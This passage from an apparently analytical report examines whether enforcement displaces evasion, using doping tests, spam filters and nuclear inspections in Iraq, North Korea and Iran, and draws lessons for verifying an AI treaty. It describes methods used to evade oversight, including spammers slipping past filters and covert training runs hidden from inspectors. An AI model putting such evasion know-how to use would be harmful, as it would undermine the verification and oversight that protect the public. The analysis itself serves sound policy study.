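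The comparison is also a weak test of the passport because athletics had been testing blood since 2001 and announced the 2011 programme in advance, so some athletes had probably stopped doping or changed methods before the first measurement. The estimates assume doping with small amounts of EPO and may miss other kinds. The data do show that the passport did not quickly eliminate blood doping.

An anonymous survey at the 2011 championships estimated that 44% of athletes had doped, a far higher figure. Chance determined which question each athlete answered, so no single answer was incriminating. The survey covered every drug and every event, which explains part of the gap. Faiss and colleagues suspect that some athletes also mistook ordinary medicines for doping. If the survey is roughly right, though, blood doping is only a small part of all doping.

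### Throwing events after out-of-competition testing

Steroids help most in events that depend on strength, and they help women more than men because women have much less natural testosterone. Women's throwing results fell after the new tests, but they should have stayed as high as before if testing had merely pushed throwers to equally good drugs.

Around 1990, sports bodies began testing athletes without warning during training, which closed the gap in testing that had made testosterone so useful to the East Germans. *Sex differences in elite track and field performances* (Collantes, Senefeld and colleagues, 2024) covers the best performances on record as of November 2023 in four running and two throwing events, counting each athlete once.

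Half of the 100 best female shot-putters achieved their best throw in 1988 or earlier. For men, the midpoint is 2007. In discus, the midpoint is 1988 for women and 2000 for men, though that difference could be due to chance. As of March 2024, the women's world records in all six events dated from 1983 to 1988.

Around 1990, as testing changed, East Germany and the Soviet Union also collapsed, and their state doping programmes ended. Athletes from Germany, Russia and their communist predecessor states account for 57% of the top women's performances before 1990 and 13% of those since. Throwing also pays less than sprinting, so talented women may have chosen other events. However, many more women took up sport after 1990, which should have raised the standard. The drop in performance is hard to explain unless it was at least partly due to less effective doping, but the data can't separate the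 effect of testing from that of the state programmes ending.

*Athlete Atypicity* finds that track and field performances generally declined after 1988 except in middle- and long-distance races. Distance runners faced the same political changes and new testing as throwers, but they also had EPO, which came onto the market in 1989 and remained undetectable for over a decade. Throwers had no comparable new drug. The contrast fits the idea that displacement depends on a good substitute, although distance running was also drawing more talent from East Africa at the time.

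### Newer drugs and bans on whole classes

The newest substitutes make the body produce more of its own EPO. When oxygen is scarce, proteins called hypoxia-inducible factors (HIFs) switch on the gene for EPO. Roxadustat, an oral anaemia drug, keeps these proteins active even when oxygen is plentiful. The resulting hormone is natural, so a test for manufactured EPO isn't enough to detect it.

However, laboratories can test for roxadustat itself, and *Roxadustat as a Hypoxia-Mimetic Agent* reports that they have found it in athletes' samples. This proves misuse, but it doesn't prove displacement because nobody knows whether those athletes would otherwise have used EPO. It is also unclear how well the drug works for them. *Pharmacological prolyl hydroxylase inhibition enhances high‐intensity exercise capacity in mice* found a benefit, but only in mice.

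Cobalt and xenon also activate HIFs. *‘Blood doping’ from Armstrong to prehabilitation* lists damage to the heart, liver, kidneys and thyroid among the effects of cobalt, and mentions reports that athletes have used xenon gas. *Annual Banned‐Substance Review 18th Edition* describes a trial that found changes in a few molecules in the blood of volunteers who took cobalt or xenon, but it is still uncertain whether these changes would work as a doping test.

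Unlike testosterone in 1980, these drugs were never left unbanned for long. WADA has prohibited HIF-activating substances as a class since 2011. According to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, WADA's 2026 list groups EPO with drugs that imitate it and compounds that act on HIFs, and bans gene doping separately.

The IOC originally banned only drugs that laboratories could test for. Some Olympic cyclists had blood transfusions just before the 1984 Games and broke no formal rule, because no test for transfusions existed. The IOC then began to prohibit methods it couldn't yet detect. Even so, no sports body had banned androstenedione, which the body turns into testosterone, when a reporter noticed a bottle of it in an American baseball star's locker in 1998. Worldwide sales soared before the IOC banned it that year.

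WADA's list now also covers unnamed and future drugs whose effects are similar to those of the drugs it names, so a chemist can't make a steroid legal by changing its structure. The 2025 draft treaty on AI takes a similar approach by limiting computing power instead of listing chip models. Banning a class of drugs gives laboratories a reason to start developing tests early, though the ban itself doesn't detect anything. The company developing efaproxiral, a drug that affects how blood releases oxygen, recognised its potential for doping and helped to create a test before clinical trials had finished.

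### Stored samples

A class ban is more useful when officials keep athletes' samples. They have stored all doping samples from the Summer Olympics since 2004, and since 2015 they have been able to retest them for up to ten years. An athlete who switches to an undetectable drug therefore risks being caught by a test developed in the next decade. In the payoff model, this raises the probability of detection even before the test exists.

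Retesting has changed the record of past Games. *Analysis of doping medallists at the Summer Olympic Games 1968–2012* found that officials identified 74% of the violations affecting medals in that period only retrospectively.

Many of these athletes had used old drugs rather than new substitutes. *Doping practices in international weightlifting* examined retests from the 2008 and 2012 Games, which produced 61 new violations. In 58 of them, the laboratory found stanozolol, the steroid for which the sprinter Ben Johnson lost his gold medal in 1988, or dehydrochloromethyltestosterone, which East Germany had used in the 1970s. The lifters had kept using these drugs because the original tests couldn't detect small traces of them. Chemists later learned to detect breakdown products that stay in the urine for much longer. In one men's weight class in London, eight lifters failed the retest, six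 of whom had finished in the top ten.

The delay makes retesting a weaker remedy for AI. An athlete can lose a medal ten years later, but if old records reveal a developer's banned training run, the developer has had the model all that time, and others may have copied it. Stored records would still help deter developers who fear later penalties.

Better detection of old steroids may also have reduced what weightlifters gain from doping. *The effect of doping, anti-doping measures, and sociological factors* cites a study in which lifters' competition results were significantly lower in 2016 to 2022, after detection improved, than in 2009 to 2015. The pandemic disrupted training and competition in the later period, so better testing may not explain the whole decline. But if lifters had switched to other drugs that worked just as well, their results should have fallen less.

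## Measurements of spam on email, social platforms and messaging

Spammers are anonymous, so it is hard to tell whether someone who posts spam on a social network used to send it by email. The claim that filters pushed spam onto other platforms therefore has to be tested indirectly. If it is true, email spam should have become less profitable, and the people or websites behind it should have appeared on the new platforms. Spam there should also have grown when filters improved, not just when the platforms became popular.

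### The decline of email spam

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, has estimated spam's share of email traffic for many years. Its *Spam and phishing in 2025* gives the figures for 2024 and 2025, and an earlier bulletin gives those for 2010 to 2012.

| Year | Spam as a share of all email | Spam messages per 100 legitimate ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 82.2% | 462 |
| 2011 | 80.3% | 408 |
| 2012 | 72.1% | 258 |
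| 2024 | 47.3% | 90 |
| 2025 | 45.0% | 82 |

Spam's share of email has nearly halved since 2010, and the number of spam messages for each legitimate one has fallen by more than 80%. Both figures measure spam relative to other email, so they can fall even if the total amount of spam doesn't. If people now send almost six times as much legitimate email as in 2010, spammers are sending about as much as they did then.

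Kaspersky's *Spam in 2012 continued decline sees spam levels hit 5 year low* attributes the decline in spam mainly to filters, which by then protected almost every email system, including free ones. Kaspersky sells filters, so it has an interest in this explanation. The decline also followed efforts in 2010 and 2011 to shut down botnets (networks of hijacked computers that send spam) and the programmes that paid spammers to promote online pharmacies.

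Kaspersky's other explanation is that legal advertising had become cheap, including on social networks. An advertiser who switches from spam to banner ads is no longer breaking any rule, so the switch isn't displacement, even if filters prompted it.

The spammers who stayed with email were probably more harmful on average. The share of emails with malicious attachments fell only slightly in 2012, to 3.4%. Darya Gudkova, who led Kaspersky's content analysis, thought criminal spam was driving ordinary advertisers away. In 2025, spam's share of email fell again, but Kaspersky (2026) counted 15% more malicious and unwanted attachments than the year before. As with car theft after immobilisers, harm has probably fallen less than the number of offences.

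The amount of spam is also a poor measure of spammers' profit. Fortune's *Why email spam is on the decline* (2013) notes that sending millions of emails costs little more than sending one, so a spammer can respond to a better filter by sending more. The number of people who click is a better guide to what spammers earn.

### Click rates on Twitter and in email

*@spam* (Grier, Thomas and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known comparison of click rates. In early 2010 the researchers collected 25 million links from a month of posts on Twitter (now X), followed each link to its final page, and checked the pages against three blacklists. The blacklists flagged about 8% of the links as leading to scams, malware or phishing (fake pages that steal passwords). When the researchers checked a random sample by hand, 26% of the links led to spam, so the blacklists had missed about two thirds of it.

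*The Role of the Underground Economy in Social Network Spam and Abuse* (Thomas, 2013) estimates the click rate of Twitter spam using click records from the link-shortening service bit.ly, which covered 245,000 of the spam links. The researchers divided each link's clicks by its reach, which is the number of posts multiplied by the number of followers who could see them. The average was 0.13%, compared with 0.003% to 0.006% in an earlier study of email spam.

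Thomas calls the Twitter click rate a rough prediction. Almost 98% of the links got no clicks, so the average depends on the few that did. The rate could also be too high, because Bit.ly counted clicks over a link's whole life, while the researchers saw only a sample of one month's posts.

Filters may explain part of the gap between the email and Twitter click rates. The email rate counts every message as seen, although filters presumably caught many of them. This would support the folklore that filtering drove spammers from email to Twitter, since blocked messages earn nothing. But Twitter users also trusted the accounts they had chosen to follow, and Twitter had no general spam filter at the time, though it blocked known malware links. Spammers therefore had good reason to try Twitter even if email had never become harder. To show that filters had reduced the profits from email, researchers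 would need click rates from before and after the filters improved.

### Whether the same spammers moved

Spam on Twitter mostly advertised different things from email spam. Grier and colleagues could sort about half of the Twitter spam by topic. Only 0.27% of that half promoted pharmaceuticals, a staple of email spam, while 11% offered to get the user more Twitter followers.

A second study, *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (Thomas, Grier and colleagues, 2011), identified spammers through Twitter's own suspensions instead of blacklists. It covered 1.8 billion posts from August 2010 to March 2011. Twitter had suspended 1.1 million of the accounts that sent them, and a manual check suggested that about 93% of these belonged to spammers. According to the study, five large campaigns controlled 145,000 accounts and sent 22% of the spam. Only one of the five advertised goods typical of email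 spam. Three sent people to real products on Amazon and earned a commission on each sale.

Thomas's thesis also compares features of email and Twitter spam, such as domain names, servers and web page text. About 90% of these features never overlapped. A filter trained on email spam missed 99% of the spam on Twitter. Thomas concludes that the two groups of spammers were entirely separate.

That conclusion is too strong, because one person can use different domains and servers on each platform. Email spammers replaced their links so often that 77% of the web-address features in their messages disappeared within 15 days. Two email campaigns run by the same spammer a month apart might therefore have had little in common technically. The Twitter sample also included some ordinary pages, such as news sites, that showed adverts from blacklisted addresses, and these pages would have reduced the overlap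 further.

In the 2010 study, however, two of the three blacklists cover domains found in spam email, and those two account for most of the spam links that Grier and colleagues identified on Twitter. Spammers were therefore promoting some of the same sites by email and on Twitter.

On the larger of these two lists, about half of the 1,620 matching domains were listed before they appeared in the Twitter data and half after. This looks more like spammers using both channels at once than leaving one for the other. The order is uncertain, though, because blacklists often add a domain late and the researchers had only one month of Twitter links.

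A shared website also doesn't prove that the same spammer was behind both campaigns. Many sellers ran affiliate programmes, which paid a commission to anyone who brought in customers. If filters made email less productive, a pharmacy could have gained customers from Twitter spammers who had never sent an email. A study that tracked only spammers would miss this displacement, because the pharmacy's business would have moved to Twitter without any individual spammer moving.

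### Whether the timing fits

Spam was already common on Twitter in early 2010, when more than 80% of email was still spam. The large drop in email spam came two years later. If spammers had abandoned email for Twitter, email spam should have declined sooner. However, profits from email may have already fallen, and spammers may have been sending more messages to make up for it.

Events in 2012 are more consistent with the popular belief that spammers move to other channels. The Washington Examiner's *‘Likejacking’* reports an estimate by Mark Risher, head of the anti-spam firm Impermium, that 8% of messages on social sites were spam, about twice the volume of six months earlier. Email spam was falling unusually fast that year.

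But social networks were also growing quickly. *Spammers target Facebook* (Carey, 2011) described Facebook, which already had 500 million users, as spammers' biggest social media target. National Law Review reported that in October 2011 Facebook put spam at less than 4% of its content. Risher was selling anti-spam software and Facebook was defending its reputation. Their figures also measure different things, so they can't be combined into a trend to compare with Kaspersky's email figures.

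### Getting past the filter without leaving email

Evidence is clearer that filters made spammers change their methods within email. Kaspersky describes some spammers using Google Forms, an online survey service. The spammer creates a survey with the scam in its description, then fills it in, giving the victim's email address as his own. Google then emails the victim a confirmation that contains the scam. Most filters accept the message because it comes from Google's servers.

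Other spammers open an account with OpenAI, type their message into the field for the organisation's name, and invite the victim to join the organisation. Some have moved QR codes from the body of an email into a PDF attachment, which Kaspersky thinks is most likely an attempt to get past filters. Spammers would have little reason to use these methods if ordinary spam still got through.

Spammers also combine channels. Some use Google Calendar invitations to give victims a WhatsApp number, then continue the conversation where email filters can't check it. Others advertise phone numbers on social networks, whose filters block suspicious links. *Angel or Demon* (2019) explains that spammers need many links to evade those filters, but fewer phone numbers. The victim then calls the spammer, and the social network has no record of what they say.

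A rise in scams on a messaging service doesn't necessarily mean that spammers have left email. They may still use email to find victims and use the messaging service only to persuade them. In that case, better email filters could reduce scams on both.

### Where scams begin now

Recent data cover scams in general, a wider class than spam, since many scams begin with an advert, a marketplace listing or a phone call. UK Finance records where British authorised transfer scams, in which the victim makes the payment himself, began:

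| Origin of the scam | Cases, 2022 | Cases, 2025 | Losses, 2022 | Losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 78% | 66% | 36% | 32% |
| Telecommunications | 18% | 17% | 45% | 28% |
| Email | 2% | 1% | 12% | 7% |
| Other | 1% | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Unknown | 1% | 11% | 4% | 24% |

Online sources account for most scam cases but only about a third of the money lost, because they include many small purchase scams. Email scams are rare but cost several times the average, so case counts alone understate the harm they do.

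The share of scams that began online seems to have fallen since 2022, but the share with an unknown origin has risen sharply. Among scams with a known origin, those that began online fell only from about 79% to 74% of cases, and rose from about 38% to 42% of losses. Even these figures are uncertain, because they come from what victims told their banks, and victims don't always know how a scam began.

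The data start too late to show a move away from email, which was already the source of only 2% of cases in 2022. "Online" is also broader than social media, although Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* treats the two as the same.

Most of the growth in spam and scams on social platforms therefore probably came from the growth of the platforms themselves. Users and legitimate advertisers moved to these platforms, and criminals would have followed them with or without email filters. The early Twitter spammers mostly sold different things from email spammers and were active before email spam fell much. Some displacement probably occurred, particularly among sellers who advertised in both places, but the available data don't allow a reliable estimate of how much.

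### What the owner of the new channel gains

Spam in a new channel also depends on how hard the channel's owner tries to stop it. Platforms have some reason to try, because spam drives users away. In 2012 Facebook told Bloomberg that it spent tens of millions of dollars on keeping its site clean, including the cost of hundreds of full-time staff.

Twitter, too, could act effectively. Thomas found that 77% of the suspended accounts lasted less than a day after their first post. Most had fewer than ten followers, so more than half of them mentioned strangers by name. Spammers could easily replace lost accounts by buying new ones in bulk. Over ten months, Thomas and his colleagues tracked 27 merchants who sold them. In the months when these merchants were active, they created 10 to 20% of the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam.

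With the researchers' help, Twitter disabled 95% of the merchants' fraudulent accounts, including some that buyers hadn't yet used. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought were already suspended on delivery. One merchant can supply many spammers, so disabling the merchants' accounts was more efficient than catching each spammer separately. But the merchants didn't noticeably raise their prices, which suggests they expected to recover.

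Paid adverts create a different incentive, because the platform earns money from the scammer. Ruth Ray of UK Finance, which represents the banks, told Computer Weekly that technology platforms were benefiting financially from fraudulent advertising. The banks would like technology companies to share their costs, but they do bear more liability. UK Finance says banks are the only sector required to reimburse victims, and that victims got back 88% of the losses covered by the mandatory rules in the first year.

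Suppose a platform earns £500 from a scam advert that costs victims £20,000. If the platform bears none of that loss, removing the advert costs it £500 in revenue plus the cost of checking, and benefits only its reputation. If it had to cover just 5% of the loss, or £1,000, removal would pay for itself as long as the checks cost less than £500.

In a trial with one major platform, UK Finance found that shared intelligence increased the detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. The platform may have little reason to pay for such improvements while banks cover most of the losses.

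A country outside an AI agreement could be in a similar position, earning money by hosting a foreign developer's data centre while other countries bore most of the risk. Better detection would help only if that country also had a reason to act on the findings, for example because its access to new chips depended on its cooperation.

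## Weapons inspections and the programmes that moved out of their view

Unlike thieves, athletes and spammers, governments can bomb a rival, expel inspectors, or spend a decade and several billion dollars on a substitute. Only a few arms control cases involve a government moving a banned programme, but inspectors and historians have examined them closely.

Some moves of this kind are lawful substitution. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleships of the main naval powers but did not limit the number of cruisers, so their navies competed in cruisers until another treaty limited those in 1930. The 1963 test ban prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after it than before, all of them underground. The ban still helped, because underground tests release far less fallout. An AI agreement would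 have similar effects wherever it left an activity unrestricted, but negotiators could see them and amend the rules. Covert displacement, where a government breaks its promise in a place the inspectors don't watch, is harder to address.

### What inspectors checked in Iraq

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the useful form. Enrichment raises that share to about 90% for a weapon.

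Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks called safeguards. A state lists its nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure, seal and film it to make sure none goes missing. Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who went to Iraq in 1991, point out in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that safeguards covered only material a state had declared. The agency could demand a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never done so.

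In 1976 Iraq bought the Osirak research reactor from France. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start, because Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* collects estimates of what it could have produced. The last column assumes a bomb with 5 kg of plutonium, which would have required a very advanced design.

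| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

All these figures depend on nobody noticing, and Reiter thinks somebody would have. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving heavy radioactive rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times. Once France noticed, it could have cut off the fuel. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, and other critics trusted the inspections less. Iraq had already kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid, and it could have used the war as an excuse to black out the cameras too. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on site in 1980 and that the IAEA afterwards accounted for all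 the fuel.

### The turn to an old method

After the raid, Iraq tried to get another reactor. According to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996), talks with France about rebuilding Osirak broke down, and in 1984 or 1985 Iraqi engineers began to design a reactor of their own. They let the project lapse in mid-1988 because enrichment had priority for money and staff. They also studied putting reactors underground to protect them from air attack, but found it too expensive.

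In late 1981, Iraq formally decided to enrich uranium, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997). Its main method was electromagnetic isotope separation, which sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply, so it lands in a different collector from the heavier uranium-238. The United States used this method for the Hiroshima bomb, then gave it up for cheaper ones and published much of the technology.

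Iraqi scientists saw advantages in a method of enriching uranium that nobody else wanted. Anyone could read about it, the main equipment wasn't on export control lists, and Iraqi workshops could build the prototypes. The machines had no fast-moving parts, and if one failed the others kept running. But the method was expensive, wasted uranium and needed a large workforce.

Foreign experts had ruled it out because of those same drawbacks. Davis and Kay call this a major intelligence error and report that some specialists still found the choice hard to believe after inspectors had begun to uncover it. The experts had not allowed for modern electronics, which made the machines more reliable than those of the 1940s. The huge demand for electricity was also not much of an obstacle in Iraq, which had cheap, unused hydroelectric power.

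Fear of detection affected how Iraq bought and built equipment. It ordered the iron cores for its magnets from European foundries as rough castings, to specifications chosen to look innocent, and finished them at home. Iraqi officials told inspectors they had rejected another method, gaseous diffusion, partly because they couldn't buy the supplies without attracting attention. According to Albright, however, Iraq worked on diffusion for years and downgraded it when progress was poor.

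Iraq could develop its separators at Tuwaitha, the same site where IAEA inspectors regularly checked the two remaining reactors, because the inspectors had rights only over declared material. The full-scale plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. It had buried power lines and a 175-megawatt substation, enough to run about 175,000 H100s in a data centre at roughly a kilowatt each. During the 1991 Gulf War, analysts had spotted the Tarmiya complex from above but thought it might make missiles or house centrifuges.

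Iraq was also building a copy of Tarmiya at Ash Sharqat, in the north. Albright thinks the aim was for one plant to survive if an enemy found the other. Only Iraqis worked on the second site, which reduced the chance of a leak.

### What ten years of secrecy produced

RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) quotes Reiter's figures for the effort of 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid, and 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. The later figures match the top of Davis and Kay's estimate of $5–10 billion for the decade, with another 20,000 workers.

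The spending may have been much lower than first estimated. Davis and Kay put the cost of the Tarmiya complex at $2–3 billion. Albright, working from seized Iraqi documents, found a building contract for about $110 million and another $55 million set aside for the chemical buildings and power supply. Those sums leave out the separators, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the early estimates. He puts the cost of the whole enrichment effort at more than $1 billion.

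The output is better documented:

| Electromagnetic separation | Enriched uranium | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha, 1988–1990 | 640 g | 7.2% | 46 g |
| Tarmiya, 1990 | 685 g | 4% | 27 g |
| Iraq's goal for one year at Tarmiya | 15,000 g | 93% | 13,950 g |

In nine years the programme collected about 0.5% of the uranium-235 it aimed to produce in a single year, and none of it could be used in a weapon without much more enrichment. The eight separators at Tarmiya ran at about 5% of their design output even in their best month.

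In 1992 Davis and Kay wrote that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Albright is more sceptical, based on the monthly production reports. He thinks Iraq could have had enough by 1992 at the earliest, and only if it had found partly enriched uranium to start from. With natural uranium it would have taken until mid-1993, and technical problems would probably have added at least a year or two in either case. On that estimate, the covert route would have taken 12 to 14 years from the raid.

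Iraq's last attempt to build a bomb returned to material that inspectors were already monitoring. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait and with its enrichment plants far behind schedule, the government ordered its engineers to make one bomb within six months from the highly enriched fuel under safeguards. Allied bombing stopped the work the following January. Safeguards had deterred Iraq from using that fuel as long as it cared about being caught. An AI treaty would face the same danger from declared data centres, which a government could seize for a banned training run once it decided to break the treaty openly.

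### Whether the strike caused the move

Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and concluded that the raid on Osirak set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route. According to the Arms Control Association's summary of this research, Iraq's nuclear effort before the raid was in "drift", with neither steady political direction nor large facilities outside the inspectors' view.

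Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who led the enrichment programme, similarly told inspectors that Iraq could not have carried out the programme without the attack. But he was speaking for a government that had just lost a war and wanted to blame Israel, and Davis and Kay noticed that these conversations had a "we hadn't cheated yet" flavour.

There is also evidence that Iraq's intent to build a weapon predated the raid. Saddam Hussein said publicly in 1975 that buying the French reactors was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build one in defiance of the treaty. Albright found that Iraqi scientists had begun work related to electromagnetic separation in the 1970s and were assessing enrichment before the raid.

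Safeguards might have pushed Iraq into secrecy even without its being bombed. Khidhir Hamza, a senior official in the programme, said in an interview that Iraq decided to build a small secret reactor because IAEA restrictions had been too tight. His testimony is weak evidence, because he has changed his account of the inspections more than once.

Iraq wanted nuclear weapons before the raid, but most of the money, staff and urgency came after it. Whether the raid helped depends on whether Iraq could have diverted plutonium from Osirak unnoticed. If it could, the raid replaced a route to a bomb that would have taken a few years with one that still hadn't produced a bomb after nine. If the French and the IAEA would have caught any diversion, the raid prevented very little and led Iraq to start a large secret programme. Reiter's evidence on the rods and the fuel supply makes it more likely that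 they would have caught it.

Iraq is therefore a poor guide to what inspections alone would do. In the payoff model, an inspection raises p, the chance of detection. An air strike also raises B, because a government that has just been bombed has a stronger reason to want the weapon.

### Inspectors who could go anywhere

After its defeat in 1991, Iraq had to let inspectors into any site. Its first declaration that April left out every enrichment and weapons plant, according to IAEA reports excerpted in *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists page. While the first team was in the country, an Iraqi fled and told the inspectors' side that he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project.

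The inspectors gave at least six hours' notice of their early visits, and the Iraqis used the time to hide equipment or bar the gate. On 28 June 1991 a team arrived at a military compound with no warning. Guards kept the team out, but inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving from the back. The trucks were carrying parts of the separators. The inspectors drove round the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. Within ten days Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme, though not yet to designing a bomb.

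Long-term monitoring followed, and by August 1996 the IAEA had carried out more than 600 inspections in two years, most of them unannounced, and found no sign of banned work. The agency warned that this did not prove there was none, since Iraq might have duplicate plants somewhere. Inspectors left in December 1998, and in 2002 Albright was deeply concerned that Iraq was making steady progress in their absence.

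The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the 2003 invasion and found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. This is the best example in arms control of a determined evader giving up rather than moving its work out of view again. Sanctions and a ruined economy also contributed, and Iraq had accepted the inspections only because it had lost the 1991 Gulf War.

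### North Korea's two routes

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut down its working reactor at Yongbyon, stopped building two much larger ones and closed the plant where it extracted plutonium from used fuel. In return, the United States promised oil and two reactors less suited to making bombs. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze, but they could not search the rest of the country.

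North Korea also acquired centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium using little electricity. Davis and Kay describe a 1,000-centrifuge plant as relatively easy to conceal. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secret enrichment and said its diplomats had admitted it, which North Korea denied. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

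North Korea did have a uranium enrichment programme. In 2010 its officials showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. It is less clear when the programme began. In 2002 the CIA told Congress that work on centrifuges had started about two years earlier, but accounts of the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who supplied some of the machines, suggest that North Korea was in contact with it by the mid-1990s or earlier. In 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies had only moderate confidence that North Korea was pursuing production-scale enrichment.

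Whether this was displacement depends partly on when the programme began. A programme already under way in 1994 can't have been a result of the freeze. A start in the late 1990s would fit displacement, but Khan was offering centrifuges to several countries at the time, and North Korea might have bought them with or without a freeze. It might also have wanted a fallback, since the promised reactors were years behind schedule.

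The freeze greatly limited North Korea's plutonium production, even if it pushed the country towards uranium. The small reactor could make about 6 kg of plutonium a year, roughly one bomb's worth, so eight years of shutdown prevented about eight bombs. The two unfinished reactors would have made enough for dozens of bombs a year, and North Korea never completed them. There is no public evidence that it had a working enrichment plant before the freeze collapsed, so displacement offset very little of this gain while the agreement lasted.

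However, about 8,000 used fuel rods were still in storage at Yongbyon, holding enough plutonium for several bombs. North Korea began extracting it within months of expelling the inspectors. An AI treaty that left chips switched off in their owners' buildings would carry a similar risk.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's members responded to Iraq in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state can choose to join. More than 140 have done so. It gives inspectors three things they lacked at Tuwaitha:

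- States must declare far more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, enrichment research, every building on a nuclear site and the manufacture of key equipment. The equipment list includes electromagnetic separators.
- Inspectors can visit undeclared buildings, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site.
- They can wipe surfaces with cloth and send the samples to laboratories that can identify single particles of enriched uranium.

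With these powers, inspectors could have walked from the reactors at Tuwaitha to the separators the same afternoon. But they would still have needed a reason to go to Tarmiya, which had no declared nuclear site nearby.

The protocol has led to the disclosure of some secret work. In 2004, months after joining it, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers and, in the 1980s, had separated a little plutonium. The experiments were embarrassing but did not amount to a weapons programme, and they had stayed hidden for years under the older safeguards.

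In Iran the largest discoveries came from sources other than inspectors. An exiled opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments exposed another, built into a mountain at Fordow, in 2009. Iran applied the protocol only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021, so neither plant is a fair test of it. Once inspectors knew where to look, their samples revealed enriched particles that Iran's declarations didn't explain, and later traces of uranium at several undeclared places, apparently from work done before 2004. Inspectors with the protocol's powers are good at following up a lead, but in both Iraq and Iran the first lead had to come from someone else.

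### Iran since the 2025 strikes

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and some were hit again in the war that began in February 2026 (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since then. The only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

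The IAEA's last figure for Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg, dates from 13 June 2025. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency can't establish how much there is now or where it is. If enriched further, 440.9 kg would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's usual yardstick.

Inspectors also cannot monitor a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report from November 2026 in which the agency says it doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

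The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

None of this proves displacement, although it clearly resembles Iraq after 1981. The uranium may be under rubble, and Iran may not have enriched any since the attack. But the strikes and Iran's refusal have certainly ended the inspectors' knowledge of material they had been measuring until that month.

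### How far the lesson carries over to AI

In Iraq, the covert work moved to buildings that inspectors had no right to enter and to a technology that experts had dismissed. An AI verifier could wrongly dismiss legacy chips in the same way if it judged them by how developers use them today rather than by what a patient government could do with them. Iraq also shows that a state may accept a route far slower and more expensive than the one it lost. Iraq achieved half a percent of its target in nine years, a return at which a fraudster would have given up.

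These cases can't show how often displacement happens, because there are only a handful and all of them were discovered. They leave out any state that hid a programme successfully and any that inspections deterred from starting one. These omissions bias the record in opposite directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

Some differences make AI harder to verify than nuclear programmes. Iraq spent most of a decade trying to make its separators work, whereas old AI chips already work. Enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, even after the machinery has gone. A training run leaves no comparable trace, so the 24 hours' notice that is tolerable in nuclear inspections might be long enough to truck the chips away. Iraq's programme also employed perhaps 27,000 people, one of whom fled and talked. A covert AI project could need far fewer people, which would leave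 inspectors with fewer potential informants.

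## Chip export controls and the observed moves to other chips and other countries

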